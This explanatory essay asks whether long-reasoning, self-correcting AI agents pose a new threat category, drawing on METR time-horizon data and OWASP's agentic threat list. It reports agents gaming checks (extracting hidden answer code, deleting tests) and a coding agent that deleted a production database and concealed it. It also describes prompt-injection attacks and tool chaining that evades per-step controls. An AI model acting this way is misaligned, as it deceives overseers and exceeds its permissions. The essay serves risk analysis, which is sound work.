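# Are Long-Reasoning, Self-Correcting AI Models a New Threat Category?

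## What changed in these models, and what the dispute is about

Long-reasoning, self-correcting AI models are language models that write out long intermediate work before they answer and correct some of their own mistakes along the way. When connected to software tools, they can keep working on a task for hours or days. Companies have sold them since late 2024. People who study AI risk disagree about whether this combination of abilities creates new kinds of danger or only more of the dangers that earlier models posed. Their answers affect whether they think rules should classify these systems by what the model can do or by how people deploy it.

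### From tokens to reasoning

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the function again. A page of output takes several hundred runs. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers that training adjusts but ordinary use does not change.

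The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, describes two main stages of training. In pre-training, developers train the model on a vast amount of text for weeks or months, which gives it broad knowledge. In post-training, they refine it for use, partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others.

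A model that must answer at once uses only a little computation on each word of its answer, however hard the question. Writing out intermediate steps first lets it use more, because each step becomes part of the text it uses to produce the next word. Ordinary models do some of this when a user asks, but reasoning models learn to do it in training. Developers give the model problems whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics and coding, let it write a long attempt at each, and adjust the weights to make the steps in successful attempts more likely. The reward usually depends on the final answer, so steps such as checking a sum or trying a second method become more common because attempts that include them succeed more often. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, dates OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, to December 2024.

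Bengio and colleagues illustrate the difference between models with and without reasoning using a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until someone grinds it, and stays dry until it drowns. The model without reasoning answered "a sugar cube" and explained how well that fitted. The reasoning model checked a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the clues, rejected two of them and chose the coffee bean. Generating the extra text uses more inference compute, the computation that goes into running a trained model. The extra text does not always help, and Bengio and colleagues note that some chains of reasoning are irrelevant or circular.

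All of this text has to fit into the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. The window also has to hold the user's instructions, the model's own reasoning and every file it has opened. A task of several hours can outgrow even a large window, and developers commonly handle this in two ways. The model can keep notes in a file and reopen them when it needs them. Or, when the window is nearly full, the surrounding software can have the model summarize the work so far, then start a fresh window that holds the instructions and the summary. The model then no longer sees anything the summary left out, which might include a dead end it already tried or a restriction the user mentioned hours earlier.

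### The agent loop

An agent is a model that runs in a loop. It chooses an action, a tool carries it out, and the result goes back into the context window for the next choice. The harness, or scaffold, is the software that supplies the tools, memory, prompts and retries. A system is the model and harness together, with their permissions and inference compute budget. Bengio and colleagues similarly distinguish GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other parts.

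Suppose a programmer has a short function that averages a list of numbers. One of its tests fails, and she asks an agent to fix it.

| Step | What happens | What kind of step it is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The model writes that it needs to see the failure first, and requests a test run. | Reasoning, then tool use |
| 2 | The harness runs the tests and returns an error: division by zero when the list is empty. | Result of the tool |
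| 3 | The model works out that an empty list has length zero. It edits the function to return no value in that case and requests another run. | Reasoning, then tool use |
| 4 | The test still fails. It expects the number 0. | Result of the tool |
| 5 | The model identifies its own edit as the mistake, changes the return value to 0 and requests another run. | Self-correction, by way of reasoning and tool use |
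| 6 | All tests pass, and the model reports back. | End of the loop |

Only step 5 is self-correction, because the bug in step 3 was the programmer's and the one in step 5 was the model's. It also matters that a failed test revealed the model's bug, because many tasks provide no such external signal.

Deleting the test was a shorter way to finish. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found similar behaviour when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The loop of trying, reading the result and revising works equally well for methods the user would have forbidden if she had thought of them.

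Earlier models could run in such a loop too, but they were bad at it. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) reviewed transcripts of failed runs by a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and by o1. Repeating an action that had already failed accounted for 12 of GPT-4's 31 failures and 2 of o1's 32. The samples are small, and o1 was failing at harder tasks because it had solved more of the easy ones. Still, chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall from 12 to 2. However, o1 gave up too early in 16 of its failed runs, compared with 8 for GPT-4. So the first reasoning models had largely stopped repeating failed actions but were not yet persistent, which is a separate trait. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues still listed recovery from basic errors in longer workflows among the things that leading systems struggle with.

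People sometimes use the term "recursive self-correction" when each repair can itself turn out wrong and need repairing. The term is easily confused with recursive self-improvement, which OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines as "the process by which AI accelerates the development of future AI systems". Self-correction happens within one task and doesn't change the model's weights. The agent that fixed the averaging function carries nothing from that job into the next unless it kept notes. Recursive self-improvement takes place over months inside the companies that build models, and it produces a new model.

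Much of the alarm of autumn 2026 concerns the second process. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) traces a good part of it to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace, mostly because of AI. They considered a figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times possible, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. The two processes are related, because an agent that repairs its own errors can take over more research work. OpenAI estimates that its agents' success rate on internal research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. But a measured speed-up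 in research is not evidence of what a single deployed agent will do when something blocks its way, which is the question here.

### How long a task an agent can finish

The usual yardstick for the change is METR's time horizon. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the organisation posts its running results, it is the length of task, in the working time of a human expert, at which an agent should succeed with a given probability, most often 50%. Kwa and colleagues built the measure from 170 tasks, nearly all in software. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation took people 9 minutes; speeding up a program that tests trading strategies took 8 hours. Skilled professionals supplied over 800 timed attempts. Each agent then tried each task about eight times, and the researchers fitted a curve to the results:

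p = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here p is the agent's chance of success, t is the time a human needs for the task, and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at zero. The fit gives values of h and β for each agent. The 50% horizon, h, is the task length at which the agent has an even chance of success, since the bracket is zero when t equals h. β determines how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

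According to METR, the horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, though it is often misread as the time an agent can run on its own. Agents typically finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do. A thousand one-hour problems in a row do not count as one longer task. The typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. This closely resembles the loop in the table above, which is why the horizon is relevant to self-correction.

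GPT-4, from March 2023, had a 50% horizon of about 4 minutes in Lee's rounding. For o1 it was 40 minutes, and for GPT-5, from August 2025, it was 3 hours. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of 16 hours, according to Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, which argues against the excitement the figure caused. METR warns that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above that length, so the figure is better stated as "at least 16 hours". At 80% success, the same model's horizon falls to 4 hours on the chart reproduced in Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Naam objects that everyday research tasks inside OpenAI and Google give 80% horizons of only minutes.

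Kwa and colleagues found that time horizons doubled every 207 days from 2019 to 2025. The pace since then has surprised people close to the measurements. In January, Cotra forecast that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. By early March, when she had joined METR, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already around 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative, though she did not take the exact number literally.

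METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), is dated 20 November 2026. It adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review. The exponential trend continues on work that a program can check, but the models' judgment lags behind. When METR's researchers asked models to design new AI evaluations, they considered none of the results useful. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, puts the time horizon of recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a working week, with a doubling time of 3.6 months. Those two figures are second-hand and deserve some caution, but they are consistent with the direction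 of earlier results.

### What hangs on the answer

The horizon measures a model and its scaffold together, because METR never tests a model alone. Its staff try out each combination on a small set of practice tasks and adjust it before the real runs begin. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR access to the model and a guide to setting up OpenAI's Codex harness. Marcus goes further and credits much of the recent advance to code interpreters, verification and harnesses, saying the model itself contributed less than the graph suggests. He offers no breakdown, so the model's share of the gain remains unclear. If he is even partly right, two companies with the same weights could run systems of quite different ability.

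The dispute over categories affects who has to test these models, and how often. If the danger lies mostly in the weights, the developer can test the model once, before release, and the finding holds for every customer. But a developer's test would cover only one arrangement out of many if much of the danger comes from tools, permissions and running time. A firm that connects the model to its payment system or servers would then have to test it too, and test again whenever it changed the arrangement, even if the weights stayed the same. Long-running models have already taken unauthorised actions, as OpenAI reported in July 2026, so somebody has to decide which tests to require.

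Outside testing today is limited for either purpose. METR (2026) summarizes a pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 that involved 10 business days of access and five tasks, and focused on what the model might do for AI research. METR did not try to judge the model's alignment (roughly, whether it pursues the aims its developers intend), and Anthropic could review and edit the summary. Ten business days may be enough to estimate an ability, but that leaves little time to observe how an agent behaves over a task that itself lasts days, in the many settings where customers will run it.

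Timing is a further difficulty, because developers use new models inside their own companies before releasing them. Bengio and colleagues point out that outsiders know especially little about how the companies evaluate and safeguard those internal systems. An agent that writes code on a developer's own servers may have broader permissions than any customer would grant it, weeks before pre-release testing starts.

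## What it takes for a threat to count as a new category

Security specialists call anything that could cause harm by some identifiable route a threat. A burglar with a copied key is a threat, and so is an AI agent that misreads an instruction and deletes a customer's files, even if nobody intended harm. Risk also includes how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) compares how two international standards define risk. ISO 31000, a general standard for organisations, defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which can be good or bad. ISO/IEC Guide 51, a safety standard, defines it by the probability and severity of harm to people, which is more useful here.

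A threat model describes a particular system, the ways it could go wrong and what its defenders will do about them. OWASP, an open project that publishes advice on software security, adopts four questions for threat modeling in its guide *Agentic AI* (2025): what the team is working on, what could go wrong, what to do about it, and whether the result is good enough. For the agent that fixed the averaging function, a threat model might record that the agent can edit the tests, that deleting a test would look like success, and that making the test folder read-only would prevent this.

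A threat category is a class of dangers that share a source, a route to harm and a suitable response. Grouping them is useful because a defender who has dealt with one should know roughly what to do about the next.

### Four tests of newness

Someone who calls a threat new may mean any of four things:

1. A new route to harm. The danger reaches its victims by a path that earlier technology did not offer.
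2. An unpredicted jump. The danger has grown by more than earlier trends gave people reason to expect.
3. Failing safeguards. Tests or defences that used to work have stopped working.
4. A different response. Defenders have to do something they were not doing before, and more of the old measures will not be enough.

Computer worms meet most of these criteria. A virus, in the older sense, is code that attaches itself to a program or disk and spreads when somebody runs the program or passes on the disk. A worm copies itself across a network without anyone's help, usually through flaws in software that is already running. In November 1988 a graduate student released the Morris worm, which disrupted thousands of computers on the early internet within about a day. The usual advice against viruses, such as refusing disks from strangers, was useless against it. The response also changed, because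 administrators had to coordinate repairs with people at other sites whom they had never met. Within weeks, the US Defense Department's research agency had set up a permanent emergency response team at Carnegie Mellon University. It is less clear that worms were an unpredicted jump, since researchers at Xerox had published an account of experimental worms in 1982, including one that ran out of control overnight, which gave its readers some warning.

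Phishing follows a different pattern. Someone receives an email that seems to come from a bank or a colleague, and gives up a password or some money. AI makes such messages cheaper to produce. According to Bengio and colleagues, many tools for making fake content cost little or nothing and require no technical skill. In one study they cite, people mistook a model's text for a human's 77% of the time after chatting with it for five minutes. The route to harm is the same as it was twenty years ago, but one old safeguard has weakened because people can no longer rely on clumsy prose to spot the fraud.

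Other defences, such as requiring staff to phone a supplier before changing its bank details, work however well the email is written. Staff have to call a known number, because listeners in another study that Bengio and colleagues cite mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time. So cheaper phishing undermines some safeguards without opening a new route of attack, and much of the remedy is to apply familiar measures more strictly. Worms did open a new route, but without a clear break from any trend.

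None of the four tests measures how much danger there is. AI policy researchers often measure that by marginal risk, the risk a technology adds beyond what existing technology makes possible. A new route to harm can add very little marginal risk if only a few people can use it, while cheaper phishing might add a lot. Nobody knows how much it has added so far. Bengio and colleagues find that reported incidents involving AI-generated content are rising, but that systematic data on the frequency and severity of AI-enabled crime is too limited to settle the question.

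Marginal risk also depends on what the model is compared with. An agent that can break into a company's network adds a lot of risk compared with a chatbot from 2023, less compared with an older model in a well-built harness, and perhaps little compared with a skilled intruder using ordinary software. The fair comparison is with the best means a given attacker could already get, which differ between a teenager and an intelligence service.

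Such an estimate can be made before anyone is harmed. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) advises the state to weigh AI's benefits against its "material risks", and it counts modelling, simulations, adversarial testing and historical cases as evidence alongside observed harm. That broader standard matters for agents that run for days, because few existed a year ago and their record of harm is therefore short.

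### Degree, kind and practical thresholds

Two things differ in degree when they have more or less of the same quantity, and in kind when one has a feature that the other lacks. A cheap phishing email differs from an expensive one in degree, while a worm differs from a virus in kind because it spreads without a person's help. The second difference can also be described as a quantity, since a virus needs one human action per infection and a worm needs zero. But zero matters because a defender can no longer stop the spread by changing how people behave. Whether a difference is one of kind therefore depends partly on the purpose of the classification.

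A smooth change can also cross a line that matters in practice. A fraudster who writes a message for one particular person gains from it, on average, when

p · V > c

where p is the chance that the target pays, V is the amount and c is the cost of preparing the message. Suppose one target in a thousand pays, and pays $2,000. Each message then brings in $2 on average. If the research and writing take $20 of somebody's time, only much richer targets are worth the trouble. Let software cut the cost to $10 and then to $5, and ordinary people are still safe. Below $2, they are all worth attacking. The numbers are invented, but they show how a steady fall in cost can produce no visible effect for years and then a large one.

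Time horizons behave in a similar way. If β in METR's curve is set to 1, with natural logarithms, an agent's chance of success is p = h / (h + t), where h is its horizon and t is the time the task takes a skilled person. An agent with a half-hour horizon completes an eight-hour task about 6% of the time. Two doublings of the horizon raise that to 20%, two more to 50%, and another two to 80%. Steady doubling is a straight line on a logarithmic plot, but over those six doublings the agent goes from useless to useful for anyone who wants that task done, including someone who wants a break-in done. So the lack of a jump in the horizon is poor evidence that nothing needs to change.

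Capability thresholds are an established way to deal with this. They are stated levels of dangerous ability at which a developer or a law requires extra safeguards, and they let institutions respond to gradual change without claiming that anything above the threshold is a new kind of danger. Bommasani and colleagues discuss policy thresholds more generally, including ones based on computation or number of users, and consider them imperfect but necessary. They recommend that policymakers start from the outcome they want, adjust the values over time, and replace the metric if it stops tracking what matters. A sceptic about new categories can accept nearly every alarming fact about reasoning agents and reply that lower thresholds and better metrics will deal with them.

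### Where existing classifications put agents

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into three groups. Malicious use means deliberately causing harm with AI. Malfunctions are cases where a system fails or behaves in unexpected and harmful ways. Systemic risks come from widespread use across society, such as effects on employment. The groups overlap, and Bengio and colleagues don't claim that the list is exhaustive.

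Bengio and colleagues discuss agents mainly under malfunctions and do not give them a separate group. They describe agents as posing "heightened" reliability risks because people have fewer chances to step in before a failure does damage. In the same chapter, they call some of these risks "novel". They list failures of tool use and failures between cooperating agents separately from fabricated facts and basic reasoning errors, which any language model can produce. They also classify loss of control as a malfunction, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. In February 2026, they judged that systems lacked the abilities needed for this.

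The scheme sorts dangers by how the harm comes about, so agents would not fit naturally as a fourth group. An official who sorts road deaths by causes such as speeding and brake failure would not add motorcycles to the list, but she might keep a second list by type of vehicle if she were deciding whether to require helmets. A reasoning agent that breaks into a server belongs under malicious use if a criminal directed it to, and under malfunctions if it did so without being directed. Whether both cases should share a label depends on whether the same remedy would help with both.

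OWASP treats AI agents as a class of their own. It has long ranked the ten most serious risks to web applications, and it later added a ranking for applications built on language models. In December 2025 it issued a separate Top 10 for agentic applications. Steve Wilson, who co-chairs OWASP's work on generative AI, said in OWASP (2025) that agents' move into real use "brings a different class of threats into clear view". *Agentic Security*, a slide presentation by one of the agentic list's leaders (Sotiropoulos, 2026), presents agentic AI as a fourth field with novel risks, alongside traditional cyber threats, predictive machine learning and language models.

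*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) gives mostly practical grounds for a separate list. It explains that the list for language models already had an entry called excessive agency, but that systems which plan, act and coordinate needed deeper treatment. It also names incidents for six of the ten entries, such as EchoLeak, in which hidden text in an email could make an office assistant send private data to an outsider. It names none for insecure messages between agents, or for cascading failures, where one agent's error spreads to others. Some of the named cases were demonstrations by security researchers, so they are better evidence that an attack is possible than of how often it happens.

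In its longer guide OWASP is more cautious about novelty, and describes agentic threats as "either new or agentic variations of existing threats". Most of the entries have a parent in the older list:

| Agentic threat | Related entry for language models | What agents add, according to OWASP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goal manipulation | Prompt injection (hidden or hostile instructions in the input) | An attacker can redirect the agent's long-term plans |
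| Tool misuse | Excessive agency | Permitted tools, including code generation, become means of attack |
| Memory poisoning | Data and model poisoning | False information enters the agent's working memory and persists |
| Cascading hallucination | Misinformation | The agent reinforces its own false statement through memory, self-review or other agents |
| Misaligned and deceptive behaviour | None named | Harmful action can arise from the agent's own reasoning, with no attacker involved |

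The row on cascading hallucination comes closest to self-correction, because it includes cases where an agent reviews its work, confirms a mistake and builds on it. But a false statement can also spread through an agent's memory, its tools or other agents, so this threat doesn't depend on self-review. OWASP also describes an attack that does depend on it, in which an agent is trapped in endless self-analysis until it can't act.

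Misaligned behaviour is the strongest candidate for a new category. OWASP separates it from hallucination on the ground that it comes from advanced reasoning and not from random error, but the examples don't separate the two so clearly. For the related entry on rogue agents, Sotiropoulos uses a Replit coding agent that deleted a production database and then concealed the deletion. He says the trouble began when the agent hallucinated a maintenance task. A scenario in OWASP's guide, in which a military drone treated its operator's abort command as an obstacle, is even weaker evidence, because the US Air Force officer behind the story said in 2023 that it had been a thought experiment.

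Outside commentary is divided as well. Security Boulevard's *OWASP Project Publishes List of Top Ten AI Agent Threats* (2025) found none of the ten threats particularly novel so far, but predicted that agents would dramatically enlarge the area that security teams have to defend. On the four tests above, that means much more work for defenders but, so far, no new route to harm. Ziosi and colleagues take a middle position, saying that frontier AI in general amplifies existing risks and also "introduces qualitatively novel challenges". These challenges concern risk management. For example, standards call for an organisation to state its product's intended use, which is hard to do for a model whose abilities depend on the prompts and tools that other people supply. Safeguards could fail in this way even if there were no new route to harm.

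OWASP's class is also broader than the one in dispute, since it covers models with tools, memory and permissions whether or not they reason at length. The case behind the entry on unexpected code execution involved Auto-GPT, an agent program released in 2023, well before the first reasoning model. It followed instructions on a web page and ran an attacker's script. If the list shows that agents deserve their own category, that category includes weak agents too, which leaves open whether long reasoning and self-correction add anything.

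### The argument, premise by premise

The following case for a new category is a reconstruction that combines claims from different parts of the debate. None of the writers discussed here defends all of it.

1. More time to reason lets a model do dangerous things it could not do before, although its weights are the same.
2. Self-correction changes how an agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer.
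3. With tools, the result is persistence: the agent keeps trying new routes to its goal after something blocks it, and some of those routes are unauthorised.
4. Attackers gain from these same abilities.
5. Tests that evaluators built for earlier models miss the danger.

Therefore, long-reasoning, self-correcting models belong to a new threat category.

The premises about reasoning time and self-correction would explain why abilities might grow faster than training alone suggests, so they bear on whether there has been an unpredicted jump. Persistence is the best candidate for a new route to harm, since a system that looks for a way round a barrier can cause damage that neither its user nor an attacker planned. The claim about attackers concerns marginal risk, and would make the matter more urgent without making the danger new in kind. If old tests miss the danger, a safeguard has failed,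 but none of the premises is that the danger needs a different response.

Because of that omission, all five premises could be true and the conclusion false. Suppose a developer accepts all five. It reruns its tests for dangerous abilities with tools attached and a much larger inference budget, and finds that the model now crosses its existing threshold for cyberattacks. It then applies the safeguards its policy already prescribes at that level. It records criminals' use of the model under malicious use and the agent's unauthorised actions under malfunctions. The developer has more work to do, but it doesn't need a new category. A threshold that counts only the computation used in training leaves out whatever extra reasoning adds later, but a better metric would fix that.

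The conclusion does not require all five premises either. Even if success still fell with task length in the same way as before, only more slowly, persistent agents might still need their own safeguards. The argument depends most on an unstated sixth premise, which is that the combination calls for a response that existing categories and capability thresholds would not lead anyone to adopt.

TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* highlights one possible new response, OWASP's principle of "least agency", which is to grant an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. It resembles least privilege, an old computer security rule that gives every user and program only the access they need. Least agency also restricts what an agent may decide for itself. It is debatable whether that makes it a new response or a stricter form of the old one. The Cloud Security Alliance,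 an industry body, sorts AI threats on OWASP's lists into those that existing controls can handle, those that require expanded controls, and those that demand entirely new ones. Only threats in the last group clearly meet the test of a different response.

A stronger candidate is monitoring the whole trajectory, the sequence of an agent's reasoning, actions and observations in one run. OWASP warns that an agent can chain tools in unexpected ways and get around security controls even when each tool enforces its own restrictions. For example, an agent might fetch sensitive records through one service and then include them in a reply to a user, with permission for each step. A monitor that checks each action separately would approve both. If persistent agents often cause harm through sequences of permitted steps, defenders will need to judge the whole sequence, and a threshold for the model's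 general ability would not give them a way to do that.

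## What more reasoning time adds to the same model

The case for a new threat category starts from the claim that more reasoning time lets a model do dangerous things it otherwise could not, even with the same weights. Researchers have mostly tested longer reasoning on mathematics, programming and exam questions, where they can vary how much a model writes and then mark the answer. Their results apply only partly to dangerous tasks, mainly because extra computation helps most when there is a way to tell good attempts from bad ones.

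### Longer reasoning and more attempts

A model can use more inference compute on a task in two ways. In sequential scaling, it reasons longer in a single attempt. In parallel scaling, it makes many separate attempts, and a person or program selects one. Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University, told the podcast 80,000 Hours that training a model is like paying for an employee's education, while letting it reason longer is like giving that employee 100 or 1,000 minutes to write a report instead of 10. To extend his comparison, parallel scaling is like giving the same 10-minute job to a hundred employees with the same education and keeping the best report.

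If every attempt has the same chance p of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 51% chance of at least one success in 14 attempts and a 95% chance in 60, although each attempt still has only a 5% chance of success.

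The user then has to find a correct answer among the 60. If the answers are programs and there are good tests for them, software can do the searching. Without such a check, the user can take the most common answer, but when a model is right only 5% of the time, that answer will often be wrong. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) averaged a model's answers to hard science questions over groups of up to 32 attempts. The random part of the error shrank in proportion to the size of the group, while the consistent part stayed the same. They add that combining attempts is impractical for an agent acting in the world, because it usually can't undo one attempt before making the next.

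The formula is also too optimistic when it uses an average success rate for a whole set of problems. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, ran OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro twice on 48 very hard mathematics problems. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4*, the model solved six problems each time, four of them the same, for a total of eight. If it had had the same one-in-eight chance of solving every problem, two runs would have solved about 11 different problems on average. The model could solve a few problems fairly reliably and had little chance with most of the others, however often it tried.

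### What the extra compute costs

Scores on reasoning tests usually rise with the logarithm of the compute. In the chart with which OpenAI announced o1, the score on AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students, climbs from roughly 20% to 80% as inference compute grows a hundredfold. Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), calls this fairly typical, though some models and tests level off sooner. Over the middle of the range it amounts to

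score ≈ 20 + 30 · log₁₀(C)

where the score is in per cent and C is the compute as a multiple of the starting amount. Ten times the compute gives 50% and a hundred times gives 80%, so the second 30 points cost ten times as much as the first.

Ord objects that this cost recurs with every use. A developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over all its customers, but a hundredfold increase in reasoning makes each task a hundred times more expensive. On his reading of the same chart, more reinforcement learning is expensive too. A hundredfold increase in that training raised the score only from about 33% to 66%, so going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much. In the podcast he described an early version of OpenAI's o3 model that wrote as much text as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to solve a puzzle his ten-year-old could do in a couple of minutes.

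Cost can also change what a capability trend means. Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* points out that METR's chart of time horizons leaves out the cost of running the agents. In *The scaling sequence discussion thread with Toby Ord*, he wrote that he wouldn't be surprised if horizons kept rising partly because developers spend more on inference. A test that ignores cost would then show steady progress even as the work became more expensive.

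Epoch AI replied in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls fast. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on Epoch AI's FrontierMath test. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Each of its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell roughly threefold in eight months. Epoch AI very roughly estimates the general trend at five- to tenfold a year. At the tenfold rate, a job that costs $50,000 when an AI can first do it would cost $500 two years later. Epoch AI concedes that the decline may slow, and that cheap models trained to imitate expensive ones do better on benchmarks than elsewhere. It also considers Ord's 10,000-fold figure uncertain, because he read it off a few points on charts with no numbers on the horizontal axis.

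The two positions are closer than they first appear, because Ord accepts that costs fall and says the speed of the fall will determine when a new ability reaches most people. At Epoch AI's rate, a hundredfold cost disadvantage disappears in two to three years. A government or a large company could therefore have a dangerous ability well before an ordinary criminal could afford it. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Ord for the podcast, saw some comfort in that delay, since researchers could use it to study such systems before they become cheap enough to run widely. But part of the fall in costs comes from newer and smaller models, so the original weights don't necessarily become cheap to run.

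All this makes it hard to say that a model simply can or can't do something. In a note on measuring ability, METR (2026) treats a model's score as a function of spending. An evaluator can report the score at a given level of spending or the lowest spending needed to reach a given score, which is finite only if the model can reach that score at all. Some evaluators instead give a model enough tokens for its score to stop rising, but METR points out that this gives no definite answer if the score never levels off.

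### One model at several budgets

The clearest case from 2026 comes from mathematics. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester runs a website that catalogues the many hundreds of problems Paul Erdős posed. For a new benchmark, Bloom chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and that he considered both interesting and difficult. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes tests of AI models on these conjectures. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which software can check every step. This gave the researchers the reliable check that repeated attempts require.

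Five models each got one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two, and the other four models resolved none. The researchers then made further attempts with the same version of Astra, using larger budgets and varying the agent's configuration. Counting every attempt, Astra resolved five:

| Problem | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each success |
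| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra solved Problems 74 and 126, the two from the original run, every time. Each successful attempt on the other three cost more than $300, so the original limit would have cut it off. Problem 1, which Erdős first posed in 1931, took 27 hours of working time in one attempt and 84 in the other. Problems 548 and 571 took repeated attempts as well as a larger budget. Since the researchers varied the budget, the configuration and the number of attempts together, the totals don't show how much each contributed.

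An accounting mistake produced a cleaner comparison, in which only the length of the attempt changed. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the researchers' software charged it at an older model's rates. Astra actually cost about twice as much, and attempts that appeared to reach the $300 limit had spent about $550. Astra disproved problem 1 during this run for $405, a result the researchers left out of its score. So the same model in the same set-up solved two problems within $300 and three within $550. One extra problem is weak evidence, and Astra might have paced its work differently if the software had shown the true budget.

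Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that the full set of attempts cost over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the original run. Spending eleven times as much produced two and a half times as many solutions. Most of the money went on failed attempts, because nobody knew in advance which problems Astra could solve. On 56 of the remaining conjectures, it made 172 attempts and solved nothing. If it had a 2% chance of success on each attempt, it would fail all 172 only about 3% of the time. Its chance on most of those problems was therefore probably below 2% per attempt, at least with budgets of that size.

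Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that mathematicians and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, many of them through OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. But the outside solvers did not work to a common budget, so their results can't show how much a single model gains from reasoning longer.

### When longer reasoning makes answers worse

More reasoning can also lower a model's score. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks where this happens. One set asks trivial counting questions with distracting details. In one example, the user has an apple and an orange, mentions a friend's riddle that gives a 61% probability that they are particular varieties, and asks how many fruits there are. With little or no reasoning, Claude Opus 4 answered nearly all such questions correctly. As it reasoned for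 longer, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90%, and it kept returning to the irrelevant probability in its written reasoning.

Gema and colleagues varied the length of reasoning in two ways. In some experiments they asked for a particular budget, and in others they let the model decide, collected five answers to each question and compared the shorter ones with the longer ones. The second method produced larger declines in accuracy. DeepSeek's R1 fell from 70% to 30% on counting questions with five distractors, and OpenAI's o3 also did worse on logic puzzles when it wrote more. But a model may write more because it has already gone wrong and is stuck. The experiments with set budgets are therefore better evidence that length itself does harm, and their results were weaker and more mixed.

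The researchers built these tasks to expose the problem, and they found no decline on several standard arithmetic tests. Some of the decline is also easy to fix. When models had to predict students' grades from their habits, longer reasoning led Claude Opus 4 to give less weight to hours of study and more to sleep and stress. A few worked examples largely corrected this. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) reports that rewarding good reasoning steps in training, as well as right answers, removed a similar decline in models that answer questions about sound. So the effect looks more like a flaw in how developers trained particular models than a limit on reasoning in general.

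But it had not disappeared a year later. *SyntaxBench* (2026) compares the same models with reasoning on and off, on tasks that involve individual characters of text. A version of Alibaba's Qwen did better without reasoning in one of the test's settings. A version of Google's Gemma did practically the same with or without reasoning on four tasks it could already do almost perfectly.

Reasoning can increase both right and wrong answers to factual questions. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports that reasoning raised GPT-5's accuracy on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, from 20.1% to 41.4%, and cut its hallucination rate from 24.5% to 14.9%. Reasoning also raised the accuracy of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 12.6% to 22.4%, but its hallucination rate rose from 29.1% to 48.1%. Gemini seems to have attempted more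 questions without getting much better at skipping the ones it would get wrong.

Longer reasoning may change the character of errors too. Suppose a model answers the same multiple-choice question 30 times. If it picks the same wrong option every time, its error is consistent, which statisticians call bias. If it picks a different option each time, the error is mostly random, or variance. Hägele and colleagues define a model's incoherence as the random share of its total error:

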